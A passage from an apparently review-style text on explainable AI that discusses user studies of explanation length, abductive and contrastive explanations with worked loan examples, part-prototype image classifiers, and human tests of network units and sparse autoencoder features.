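Without the message, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who didn't, as before. With the message, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between them was no longer significant. This supports the idea that the coefficients drew attention away from the apartment. The model showed only two coefficients, so cutting a chart to a few bars doesn't guarantee that readers will notice an unusual case.

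The participants were laypeople judging apartments, and experts might behave differently. The eight-feature model also had a negative coefficient for total rooms, because that number overlaps with bedrooms and bathrooms. An extra room that lowers the price looks like an error, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient may have confused people. Some of the harm attributed to having eight features may therefore come from this coefficient.

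### People prefer six features to three

People don't necessarily want the shortest explanation. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) showed people pairs of explanations for online advertisements and loan decisions. In each pair, one explanation had three features and the other had six. Some explanations ranked the important features, while others stated what would have changed the decision. The features also varied in how specific they were.

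The first study included 216 people, who preferred six features to three in explanations of both advertisements and refused loans. If we read the estimates as a standard logit model of choice, an average respondent would pick six features about 66% of the time for advertisements and 72% for loans, other things being equal. The second study had 960 respondents and covered only loans for a laptop or a home. People again preferred six features, but the difference was not significant for refused laptop loans.

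Respondents said which explanation they would prefer if they were a fictional customer, such as Vero, who had just seen a fashion advertisement. Ramon and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the longer explanations better. Given this preference, though, a lender who cuts every explanation to three features may leave customers feeling that they haven't heard the whole story.

### How readers use the scores

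Adding features may also change how people read a chart. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports a study in which 20 students thought aloud while predicting an AI's decisions from five features, such as a wine's alcohol content and acidity. Some students saw signed scores, some saw only how important each feature was, and some saw no scores. Even with only five features, the students who saw no scores concentrated on a few and ignored the rest.

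Students who saw signed scores all compared the total length of the bars on each side, usually looking only at the longest ones unless the result was close. Students who saw unsigned scores used more varied strategies, some of them mistaken. One student looked for patterns in the scores alone and concluded that the wine was of one type whenever acidity mattered more than alcohol.

A larger experiment with 335 people found similar strategies. People who could see signed scores predicted significantly better than people who had never had an explanation. But those scores explained the same case they had to predict, so tests without scores provide better evidence. In those tests, people who had trained with scores generally still did better than those who hadn't, though the significance varied between datasets.

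Bin Rawshan and colleagues varied the number of features only for simulated readers, using a computer model of memory and attention fitted to data from human participants. As the number of features rose from one to nine, accuracy fell without scores, fell less with unsigned scores, and rose with signed scores. The simulated readers with signed scores could add up the bars to get the answer, however many there were. The simulation also assumed that people use the same strategies with nine features as with five. The researchers present these results as hypotheses to test on people.

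*Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a similar simulation to compare ways of reading a model's weights. On wine data, simulated readers were right 73.3% of the time when they relied on feature attributions and 48.1% when they approximated the model's calculation. On mushroom data, approximating the calculation worked better. Poor memory also hurt this method more, because it requires remembering intermediate results. If people behave the same way, extra features should hurt most when readers try to calculate the output, as in the apartment experiments.

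### Is there a maximum number of features?

None of these experiments supports a specific limit on the number of features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared two features with eight, so their results don't show whether performance gets worse at three, at seven or gradually in between. Ramon and colleagues measured preferences for three and six features. Of the more recent experiments on people, *CoAX* used five features throughout, and Baer and colleagues varied how correct a heatmap was but not its size.

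Miller's figure of seven items doesn't establish how many features people can understand, because it applies to short-term memory and readers can keep a chart in view. Any limit would probably also depend on the task. Most people can quickly find the longest of thirty bars but can't multiply eight coefficients by eight values in their heads.

A fixed limit would also suit some models much better than others. In the apartment experiments, two features were enough to reproduce the predictions of an eight-feature model, so readers would have lost almost nothing if the other six had been left out. But Eva's lender weighs eleven conditions equally, and she couldn't tell from a chart of any five that the other six count just as much.

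## Are explanations with logical guarantees short enough to read?

An abductive explanation lists a set of values that guarantees the outcome on its own, so it can show Eva how many of her eleven conditions would have been enough for approval, which her bar chart can't. The guarantee makes the explanation longer, and a single decision can have hundreds of such explanations.

### Guaranteeing an outcome and changing it

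Write κ for the model, *v* for an applicant's values and *x* for any possible application. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, start from the condition that a set of features *X* guarantees the output:

$$\forall x:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in X} x_i=v_i\Bigr]\rightarrow \kappa(x)=\kappa(v)$$

In words, everyone who shares the applicant's values on *X* gets the same decision. *X* is an abductive explanation if it meets this condition and no smaller set inside it does. For a contrastive explanation *Y*, the condition is that changing only the features in *Y* can alter the decision:

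$$\exists x:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\notin Y} x_i=v_i\Bigr]\wedge \kappa(x)\neq\kappa(v)$$

Again, no smaller set inside *Y* may meet it.

Each abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. If it shared none with one of them, all the features in that contrastive explanation would be free to change, and changing them could change the decision. A set that overlaps every set in a collection is called a hitting set. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

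Programs can use this relation to find every explanation of a decision. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) adapts an algorithm that alternates between the two kinds. For Ben, who has a high income and a steady job but has missed payments, the program could start by fixing no features. That doesn't guarantee approval, so changing all three features can alter the decision, and the program shrinks that set to the job alone. Next it fixes the job, the smallest set that contains a feature from this explanation. That doesn't guarantee approval either, so the program shrinks the set of remaining features to income. The smallest set that contains a feature from each explanation is now income and job, and fixing both does guarantee approval. The search ends there because no other candidates remain.

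### Finding one explanation by deletion

A program can find a single abductive explanation by starting with all the applicant's values and discarding the unnecessary ones. It uses a solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical statements and can prove when none exist.

1. Fix all eleven of Eva's values, which certainly guarantees her approval.
2. Free one value, such as her income, and ask the solver whether the lender could refuse anyone who matches the other ten.
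3. If the solver proves that this is impossible, leave income free for good. If it finds such an applicant, fix income again for good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other values in turn.

For Eva, the program can delete the first five conditions because at least six fixed conditions remain each time. Deleting the sixth would leave five, and the lender refuses someone who meets only those five. The program therefore keeps the sixth condition and, for the same reason, the five after it. One pass is enough, since a condition that is necessary when many others are fixed is still necessary when fewer are.

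The explanation depends on the order in which the conditions are listed. Eva's explanation consists of the last six conditions, so if income comes first, the explanation omits it, even though the model gives every condition the same weight. A lender could therefore keep a condition out of the explanation by listing it first.

### How many explanations does one applicant have?

Any six of Eva's conditions form an abductive explanation, so she has 462 of them, the same as the number of exact approval rules. She also has 462 contrastive explanations, because the lender would refuse her only if at least six conditions failed. The table shows how both numbers depend on how many conditions an approved applicant meets.

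| Conditions met | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1, with six conditions | 6, with one condition each |
| 7 | 7, with six conditions each | 21, with two conditions each |
| 8 | 28, with six conditions each | 56, with three conditions each |
| 9 | 84, with six conditions each | 126, with four conditions each |
| 10 | 210, with six conditions each | 252, with five conditions each |
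| 11 | 462, with six conditions each | 462, with six conditions each |

The most clear-cut decisions have the most explanations. Abductive explanations always contain at least six conditions, while contrastive ones are short for borderline cases. The same numbers apply to refusals if we count failed conditions instead of met ones. For example, an applicant who meets five conditions and fails six can get the loan by fixing any one of the six, so a contrastive explanation is shorter and more useful to them.

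Showing Eva one explanation out of 462 keeps the text short but may mislead her. She might conclude that the six conditions it lists are required, when none of them is. The phrase "any six of the eleven" would prevent this, but a list of features can't express it.

### Settling for 90% certainty

Explanations become shorter if a high probability is good enough. Izza and colleagues call a set *S* of features δ-relevant if

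$$\Pr\bigl(\kappa(x)=\kappa(v)\mid x_S=v_S\bigr)\ \ge\ \delta.$$

That is, at least a fraction δ of the applications that match the applicant's values on *S* get the same decision. In this probability, all combinations of the other values count as equally likely.

If we fix four of Eva's conditions, the lender approves any applicant who meets at least two of the other seven. Of the 2⁷ = 128 combinations, one meets none and seven meet exactly one, so the probability of approval is 120/128.

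| Conditions fixed | Probability of approval | Number of such sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 462 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 462 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 330 |
| 3 | 85.5% | 165 |

A threshold of 90% therefore shortens Eva's explanation by a third, from six conditions to four. It does much less to reduce the number of explanations, since 330 sets of four remain. The lender also refuses one in sixteen of the combinations that contain a given set of four, so a reader must remember that the rule has exceptions.

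Deletion is less reliable when the threshold is below 100%. Freeing a value can raise the probability as well as lower it, so a program may keep two values that it could have dropped together but not one at a time. This was rare in the decision trees that Izza and colleagues tested. On census data with a 90% threshold, 96.4% of the sets that their deletion algorithm found contained no smaller set that met the threshold.

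### Conditions that a tree path doesn't need

When the path through a decision tree is used as an explanation, it often contains more conditions than the guarantee requires. In the original loan tree, for example, the path for an applicant with a high income and a clean record includes a question about whether they have a steady job, although either answer leads to a leaf that approves the loan. A condition on a path matters only if failing it can lead to a leaf with a different output, and a reader who follows one path doesn't see where the other branches end.

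Izza and colleagues measured the difference on trees trained on real data, explaining up to 500 cases per dataset. The table gives averages for five of the datasets.

| Data | Forks on the path | Features for a guarantee | Features for 95% | Features for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 10.7 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Letter recognition | 11.8 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Soybean diseases | 7.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
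| Chess endgames | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Spam email | 8.5 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The guaranteed explanations were shorter than the paths on every dataset, but relaxing the guarantee shortened them by very different amounts. A 90% threshold removed two thirds of the features for spam but hardly any for letters. Averages also don't show the longest guaranteed explanations, some of which had eleven features on the census data.

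The first two columns of numbers aren't fully comparable. A path can test the same feature several times, such as age above 30 and later age below 50, and each test counts as a fork, whereas age counts only once in the explanation. The explanation also fixes the exact value, such as an age of 41, so it applies to fewer people than a path that accepts a range. The explanations are shorter than the paths partly because of these differences.

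### Estimating the probability from samples

Anchors, a method published by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in 2018, also looks for a short rule that holds with high probability. It only runs the model on samples, so it doesn't require access to the model's internals. It starts with an empty rule and tries adding conditions that the case being explained meets. For each candidate rule, it generates altered inputs that still meet the rule's conditions, and estimates the rule's precision as the share of them for which the model's output stays the same. It extends the most promising candidates until one appears to reach the required precision, favoring rules that apply to many inputs.

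An estimate can miss rare exceptions. Any five of Eva's conditions lead to approval in 63 out of 64 combinations. If a program tested such a rule on 100 random combinations, there would be about a 21% chance that it found no refusals, in which case the rule would wrongly appear to guarantee approval.

State and colleagues ran Anchors on the XGBoost model from their census experiment. When they asked for 80% precision, the rules had 1.6 conditions on average and reached 88.7% precision. When they asked for 95%, the average length rose to 2.7 conditions, but the average precision was only 93.0%.

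Anchors did much worse on the census tree that Izza and colleagues used, which had 1,241 nodes. Its rules averaged 7.0 conditions with 76.8% precision in one setting and 10.0 conditions with 93.7% precision in another, although an average of 6.8 features was enough to guarantee the prediction. Izza and colleagues calculated precision as if all combinations of feature values were equally likely, which puts Anchors at a disadvantage if its samples follow a different distribution. Still, the two experiments show that Anchors can produce rules with two conditions or ten on census data, depending on the model and the settings.

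### Letting the reader restrict the answers

ReasonX, a tool from State and colleagues, lets users reduce the number of explanations by adding constraints. It turns each path of a decision tree into a set of inequalities. Users can add their own, for example to keep a feature unchanged, and a solver finds the paths that are compatible with all the added inequalities.

In one demonstration, the tree predicts a low income for a 19-year-old man because his capital gain is at most $5,119, his education level at most 12.5 and his age at most 30.5. ReasonX returns two contrastive rules, one of which requires him to be older. Once the user specifies that his age must stay the same, only one rule remains, and the closest change that satisfies it is a capital gain just above $5,119.

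The number of contrastive rules grows quickly with the depth of the tree. For surrogate trees that imitate XGBoost on the census data, State and colleagues report these averages:

| Depth of the surrogate | Conditions in the rule for the actual output | Contrastive rules | Contrastive rules with race and sex fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 12.5 |

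User constraints reduce the number of rules but make each rule longer, because every fixed feature adds a condition. Fitting the tree only to the neighborhood of one case shortens the rules. At depth three, the rule for the actual output averaged 1.3 conditions with this method instead of 3.0.

ReasonX explains the actual output with a whole path through a decision tree, so its explanations can contain unneeded conditions like those described above. When the tree is a surrogate for a black box, the rules can also be wrong about the black box. State and colleagues found that ReasonX's depth-three rules had a precision of 96.4%, compared with 88.7% for the shorter rules from Anchors. But ReasonX gave no rule for 19% of cases, and some of its advantage may come from leaving out difficult cases.

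### From pixels to concepts

Formal explanations are hard to compute for neural networks. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features, so deletion takes 784 solver queries, each of which is hard to answer for a network. Even if the solver answered them all, the explanation would only list pixels. Izza and colleagues wrote in 2022 that formal explanations were practical for trees, random forests and several other types of model, but did not scale to neural networks. In 2026, Canizales and colleagues still described the computational demands of constraint solving as an obstacle for state-of-the-art models.

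Canizales and colleagues instead use concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" as the interpretable units. They locate each concept as a direction in the network's internal representation using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. They can then erase a concept by setting its strength to zero. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that changes the prediction when erased. For one group of ship images, "harbour" alone preserved the prediction.

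This approach replaces the solver with an assumption. With 300 concepts and an explanation that names ten of them, a full check would have to cover 2²⁹⁰ combinations of the other 290. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original prediction. Under that assumption, a single run with the other 290 concepts erased is enough to check the explanation. Their tests on samples supported the assumption, but the guarantee still depends on it and on the method of erasing concepts.

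The number of explanations remains very large. In the most exhaustive search, correctly recognized images of cars averaged 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations. Satellite images of lakes that a model mistook for pasture had more than 10,000 abductive explanations each.

A few explanations can nevertheless cover many images. Canizales and colleagues looked for explanations that apply to a whole group, such as all the cat images that a model gets right. In each of the four groups in their main analysis, five or fewer explanations covered every image with the best method of erasing concepts, and ten or fewer usually did with the next best. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer explanations did. The groups included only images for which erasing the entire vocabulary of concepts changed the prediction, so the figures leave out decisions that the concepts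 could not explain.

Short explanations in familiar words can still be baffling. For satellite images of annual crops, the five most widely applicable explanations included "fairy" and "coal". These words may appear because the model relies on irrelevant patterns, or because the translation into concepts went wrong. Canizales and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge which concepts were relevant instead of asking people.

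Some systems avoid the translation by learning logic rules over named concepts from the start. Inductive logic programming, for example, takes cases described by named properties and relations and searches for rules that separate the classes. Someone must first describe every case in those terms, which is easier for a table than for a photograph.

### Do people understand shorter logical explanations better?

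*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested two ways of shortening explanations that come from logic programs. The first removes conditions that don't help distinguish the cases in the task, such as spiky leaves when every flower has them. The second merges values with the same effect, so that "water" and "mud" become "water or mud".

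Participants learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each of the three, they saw two positive examples with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations. One group saw full explanations, another saw them with details removed, a third with values merged, and a fourth with both changes. The paper reports 99 participants, but its group sizes add up to 97.

| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy compared with full explanations | Speed compared with full explanations |
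|---|---|---|---|
| Details removed | 15 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Values merged | 19 | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Both | 44 | Significantly higher | Significantly faster |

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that merging improves understanding and removal saves effort. The evidence that removal saves effort is indirect, because removal made people significantly faster only when combined with merging. The groups were small and the overall effect on accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049), so removal alone may have a benefit that the experiment did not detect.

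Of the two, removal is closer to what the deletion algorithm does, though the algorithm drops a value only if the prediction stays the same for every possible input that shares the remaining values. If the result carries over to logical explanations, cutting an explanation to a minimal set may help readers less than grouping the remaining values. Lage and colleagues found earlier that named groups of conditions slowed people down, but readers don't have to look up a separate definition for "water or mud".

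Across all groups, people correctly judged 82% of the positive cases and 70% of the negative ones. They had seen only positive examples. An abductive explanation has a similar gap, since it identifies some applicants the lender is sure to approve but none it will refuse.

People tend to say that shorter logical explanations are easier to understand. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared explanations of a scheduling system's decisions. 64.1% found an explanation of length two easier to understand than one of length three. When the longer explanation had length four, the reported effect size corresponds to about 81%. The researchers asked for opinions and did not test whether participants could use either explanation.

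But a minimal set leaves out the rules that connect the conditions to the outcome, and many participants in the study by Blom and colleagues appreciated those rules.

Research on abductive and contrastive explanations has mostly treated brevity as evidence that people understand an explanation. Izza and colleagues argue for shorter explanations because human cognition is limited, and Canizales and colleagues because simpler explanations are better, but neither team tested readers. State and colleagues leave user studies to future work. Anchors is an exception, since Hase and Bansal included it in their simulation tests. A similar test for abductive explanations could show people one set of six conditions for Eva's approval, then ask whether the lender would approve someone who meets a different set of six.

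## Do people see what a prototype or example is meant to show?

Readers have to work out for themselves which properties of an example matter, and how hard this is depends on what they are looking at.

A whole-case example is a complete past case, such as the file of the earlier applicant most similar to Ana. Hase and Bansal used whole cases when they compared prototypes with LIME and Anchors. An image-part prototype is a small region of a training photograph, such as a bird's red throat, which a model compares with parts of a new photograph. Researchers also use examples to study a single unit inside a network, rather than a particular decision. A unit is one of the values the network computes on the way to its output. Researchers collect the images or passages that activate the unit most strongly and look for what they have in common.

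### From image patches to a class

The first part-prototype classifier was ProtoPNet, published in 2019. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, review 53 papers on this type of model, 42 of them about images and only two about text. ProtoPNet works in four steps:

1. A neural network turns each patch of the image into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. The model measures the distance from every patch vector to every prototype vector and converts it into a similarity score. A smaller distance gives a higher score.
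3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the score of the most similar patch.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each class. The class with the highest total wins.

Write *z<sub>i</sub>* for the vector of patch *i*, *p<sub>k</sub>* for prototype *k*, and *w<sub>c,k</sub>* for the weight of prototype *k* in class *c*. If all vectors have length one, a simple version of the calculation is

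$$s_k=\max_i\Bigl(1-\tfrac12\lVert z_i-p_k\rVert^2\Bigr),\qquad y_c=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,s_k.$$

The expression in brackets is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it lies between −1 and 1. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) and *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) use this cosine to measure similarity, while ProtoPNet calculates similarity from distance.

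Suppose a photograph of a hummingbird has three patches, and each vector has only two numbers. The model has prototypes for a red throat, a long beak and a striped wing. The table gives the similarity of each patch to each prototype.

| Patch | Vector | Red throat (1, 0) | Long beak (0, −1) | Striped wing (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throat | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Beak | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
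| Background | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The throat patch, for example, is at a squared distance of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4 from the throat prototype, so its score is 1 − 0.4/2 = 0.8. The highest scores for the throat, beak and wing prototypes are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. If the throat and beak each have a weight of 1 for hummingbirds, and the wing has a weight of 2 for sparrows, the hummingbird gets 1.6 points and the sparrow 1.2.

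The model gives the sparrow points for a striped wing that isn't in the photograph. For each prototype, it uses the patch of the photograph that matches best, even if the match is poor, and the patch closest to the striped wing is the throat. A reader who checks this part of the explanation sees a throat next to a wing, with a similarity of 0.6.

Some newer models scale each patch's prototype scores to add up to 1, so a single patch can't strongly match several prototypes at once. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) and PIP-Net (2023) both use this method. PIP-Net can also leave an image unclassified when it finds no good match.

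ProtoPNet's prototypes start as vectors with no pictures attached. During training, ProtoPNet replaces each one with the vector of the nearest patch in a training image, and readers see that patch.

### How many prototypes does a reader have to check?

For a standard dataset of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. Explaining one prediction takes ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, similarity scores and weights. ProtoTree, which uses prototypes as the questions in a decision tree, has 511 forks for the same birds and up to ten steps per image. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found in pilot studies for *HIVE* that all this was too much for participants. In the main experiments, they asked people to make only the last two decisions in the tree and left out most of ProtoPNet's technical details.

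Elhadri and colleagues attribute some of the excess prototypes to giving every class a fixed number. Several species may have the same kind of beak, so a model that can't share prototypes between species stores nearly the same beak several times. Later models merge, share or prune prototypes, but researchers still don't know how to find the best number. A smaller set is easier to read, but a larger one lets the model learn more meaningful prototypes.

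A model with a small collection of prototypes can still need many of them to explain each decision. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, measured how often a model made the same decision when they kept only its most strongly activated prototypes. ProtoPool, which shares prototypes between classes, had only 202 for the bird data, but just 12% of its decisions stayed the same with the top ten, and 39% with the top hundred. ProtoPNet had about ten times as many prototypes as ProtoPool but needed relatively few per image.

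Adding prototypes to each class can also change how a model uses them. OPAL reserves *m* prototypes for each class and compares the image's scores with a reference vector that gives them equal weight. The cosine between the two vectors is 1 if the evidence is spread evenly over the class's prototypes, and 1/√*m* if it all comes from one (0.58 for three prototypes, 0.32 for ten). The design therefore favors decisions that rest on every prototype of the class, which gives a reader *m* image regions to check. If a person would recognize a bird by its throat alone, most of these regions may add little.

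### When similar vectors don't look similar

Even a short explanation fails if people can't see the resemblance it is meant to show. In the HIVE experiments, Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the image. For ProtoTree, these ratings were almost unrelated to the model's similarity scores, with a correlation of 0.06. There was no significant agreement for ProtoPNet either.

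Prototypes can be hard to interpret, partly because a similarity score doesn't show whether two patches match in shape, color or texture. Patches are also usually rectangles, which can contain several things at once. Elhadri and colleagues note, for example, that in a model that predicts house prices from photographs, the patches are so large that a reader can't tell which element of the scene matters. Part-prototype models can also mark the wrong pixels as the basis for a prediction, as in studies cited by Turbé and colleagues.

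Ma and colleagues try to avoid the problem with rectangles by building each prototype from several small patches. The patches must lie close together, but their arrangement can change with the bird's pose, and the model drops any that don't fit with the others. The prototype's score is the sum of the cosines for the remaining patches, scaled up to compensate for the dropped ones. The patches can outline a beak more tightly than a rectangle can, but the reader still has to guess whether the beak's color or its shape affected the score.

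HIVE consisted of 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. The table gives the results for birds. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps.

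| Explanation | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Found the correct one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. In the last column, guessing gives 25%, and the model's own prediction was always correct. ProtoTree did worst. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so they could read a tree but had trouble judging whether a prototype was present in the image.

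In these tasks, people judge whether a prediction is right rather than what the model will predict. Someone may understand that a model chose a species because of the bird's beak and still not know whether that species is correct. The results are therefore better evidence of how well explanations help people catch mistakes than of how well people understand the explanations.

Participants also rated their own understanding on a five-point scale. The average was 3.8 after the task and 3.5 after they saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than expected, and nobody said they had done better.

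### Judging a prototype and predicting a decision

Davoodi and colleagues criticized HIVE for testing only two prototype models on one dataset, for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, and for hiding how strongly each prototype was activated. They separately tested the prototypes, the matches and the final decision, using photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs.

In the first test, participants saw two prototypes from different models and chose the one that marked a relevant, identifying part of the subject, or answered "both" or "none". In the second, they did the same for pairs of a prototype and the image region it matched, and judged whether the prototype and region showed the same thing. In the third, they saw the ten most active prototypes for an image and named the class the model had chosen.

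| Model | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Model's decision named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

The three measures gave very different results for the same models. Participants accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but found fewer than half of its matches similar. They named 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions correctly, although most of its matches didn't look similar to them.

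They could do this because the explanation nearly gave the answer. Each prototype was labelled with its class number and a confidence score, and participants were told that the model chose a class by how similar and how frequent its prototypes were. A participant could add up the scores for each class without looking at the birds. With ProtoPool, each prototype had three class numbers, and accuracy fell to 48.8%. The test also included only images where the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision, which excluded most of ProtoPool's bird classifications.

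The high scores show that people can follow the last step, the weighted sum. To test whether people understand the prototypes, researchers would have to remove the class numbers and scores, or ask about new images.

*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) cites a user study in which sharing prototypes between classes made ProtoPool significantly less interpretable than ProtoPNet. The paper's own models learn prototypes from heartbeat recordings without using diagnoses, then assign them to diagnoses. People judged the resulting prototypes and explanations more favorably than those from models trained on diagnoses. This result again measures how explanations look to people, not how well people can predict the model.

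### Splitting a prototype that mixes two things

A prototype can seem clear in one image and still represent several different things. Researchers check for this by collecting the patches that activate it most across many images and comparing the body parts they show. The prototype's purity is the share of these patches that show the most common part. If eight of ten patches show a beak and two show a wing, the purity is 0.8.

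Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, report an average purity of 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.13 for ProtoTree on the bird data. Yet participants in Davoodi and colleagues' study accepted far more of ProtoTree's prototypes than of ProtoPNet's. The two studies trained their models separately, but the rankings can also differ because participants judged one patch at a time. A clearly marked beak in one image doesn't show whether the prototype also matches wings in others. Purity is also approximate for this dataset. Turbé and colleagues point out that the data give only a point for each body part, so researchers draw a box of fixed size around it.

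Michalski and colleagues let users repair inconsistent prototypes in PIP-Net. Suppose a prototype responds to both heads and wings. The procedure has three steps:

1. The user labels its patches as concept A (heads), concept B (wings) or something else.
2. The program copies the prototype, along with its weights for each class.
3. It trains one copy to respond to the heads and the other to the wings, while the rest of the network stays frozen.

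The copies separate easily because a higher score for one PIP-Net prototype on a patch lowers the scores of the others. The program also trains both copies to ignore patches that belong to other prototypes.

In the user study, 54 people (18 per dataset) each examined ten prototypes that an algorithm had picked as the most inconsistent.

| Dataset | Judged inconsistent before | Judged more consistent after the split | Agreement between users on the labels | Mean time |
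|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% | 6 min 9 s |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% | 9 min 45 s |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% | 7 min 58 s |

Splitting ten of the bird model's prototypes raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without lowering the model's accuracy of 84.3%. But on an artificial dataset, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

The purity figures are better evidence that splitting works than the users' ratings are. Participants rated each split just after asking for it, and no group rated prototypes that the program had left unchanged. Participants also didn't predict any of the model's decisions. A split may make each prototype clearer and more consistent, but it also makes the explanation larger by adding a prototype. For pets, users agreed on only half of the labels, probably because some prototypes mixed more than two concepts. With that much disagreement, two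 people could end up with different explanations from the same original model.

### Do larger networks have clearer units?

A larger network has more units, so each could specialize in one recognizable thing. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this idea in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), using 767 units from nine image models. The models had 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

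Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images activated it more. This is a forward simulation of one unit instead of the whole model. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither more parameters nor more training data helped. People did slightly worse on the newest models than on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. Synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible, were less helpful than photographs for every model tested with both. The researchers made no synthetic images for the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to do so.

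The 80% came from the easiest possible test, in which the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models, using less extreme images. When they drew the strongly activating image from around the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned to recognize a unit's most extreme inputs but not its usual behavior. Units that people found easy in the first test often became hard in the second.

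Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this kind of test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because they could rule out one answer that looked like the weakly activating examples. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Those scores are 23 points above the new baseline for ResNet-50 and 27 points above it for ViT-B/32, which reverses the order of the two models. Small differences between models in the 2023 study are therefore unreliable, though a flaw of this size isn't evidence that larger models are clearer.

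Colin and colleagues designed two tests in which people could not succeed by ruling out a wrong answer. In one, people saw examples of what activates a unit, then clicked where they expected the unit to respond in a new image. In the other, they described the unit in their own words. The researchers then measured how well the descriptions fitted the unit's images and how closely they agreed with one another.

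They also used a different kind of unit, because an ordinary unit often responds to several unrelated things. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a longer list of units, with only a few active at a time. Researchers usually call these units "features", although they are part of the model's computation and not of its input.

The analysis covered 377 participants and about 13,400 responses. Two of the six models were trained on labeled images, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections for general use. A click scores 50 if it lands where the unit's activation is average, and 100 if it lands on the peak.

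| Model | Training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labeled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labeled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

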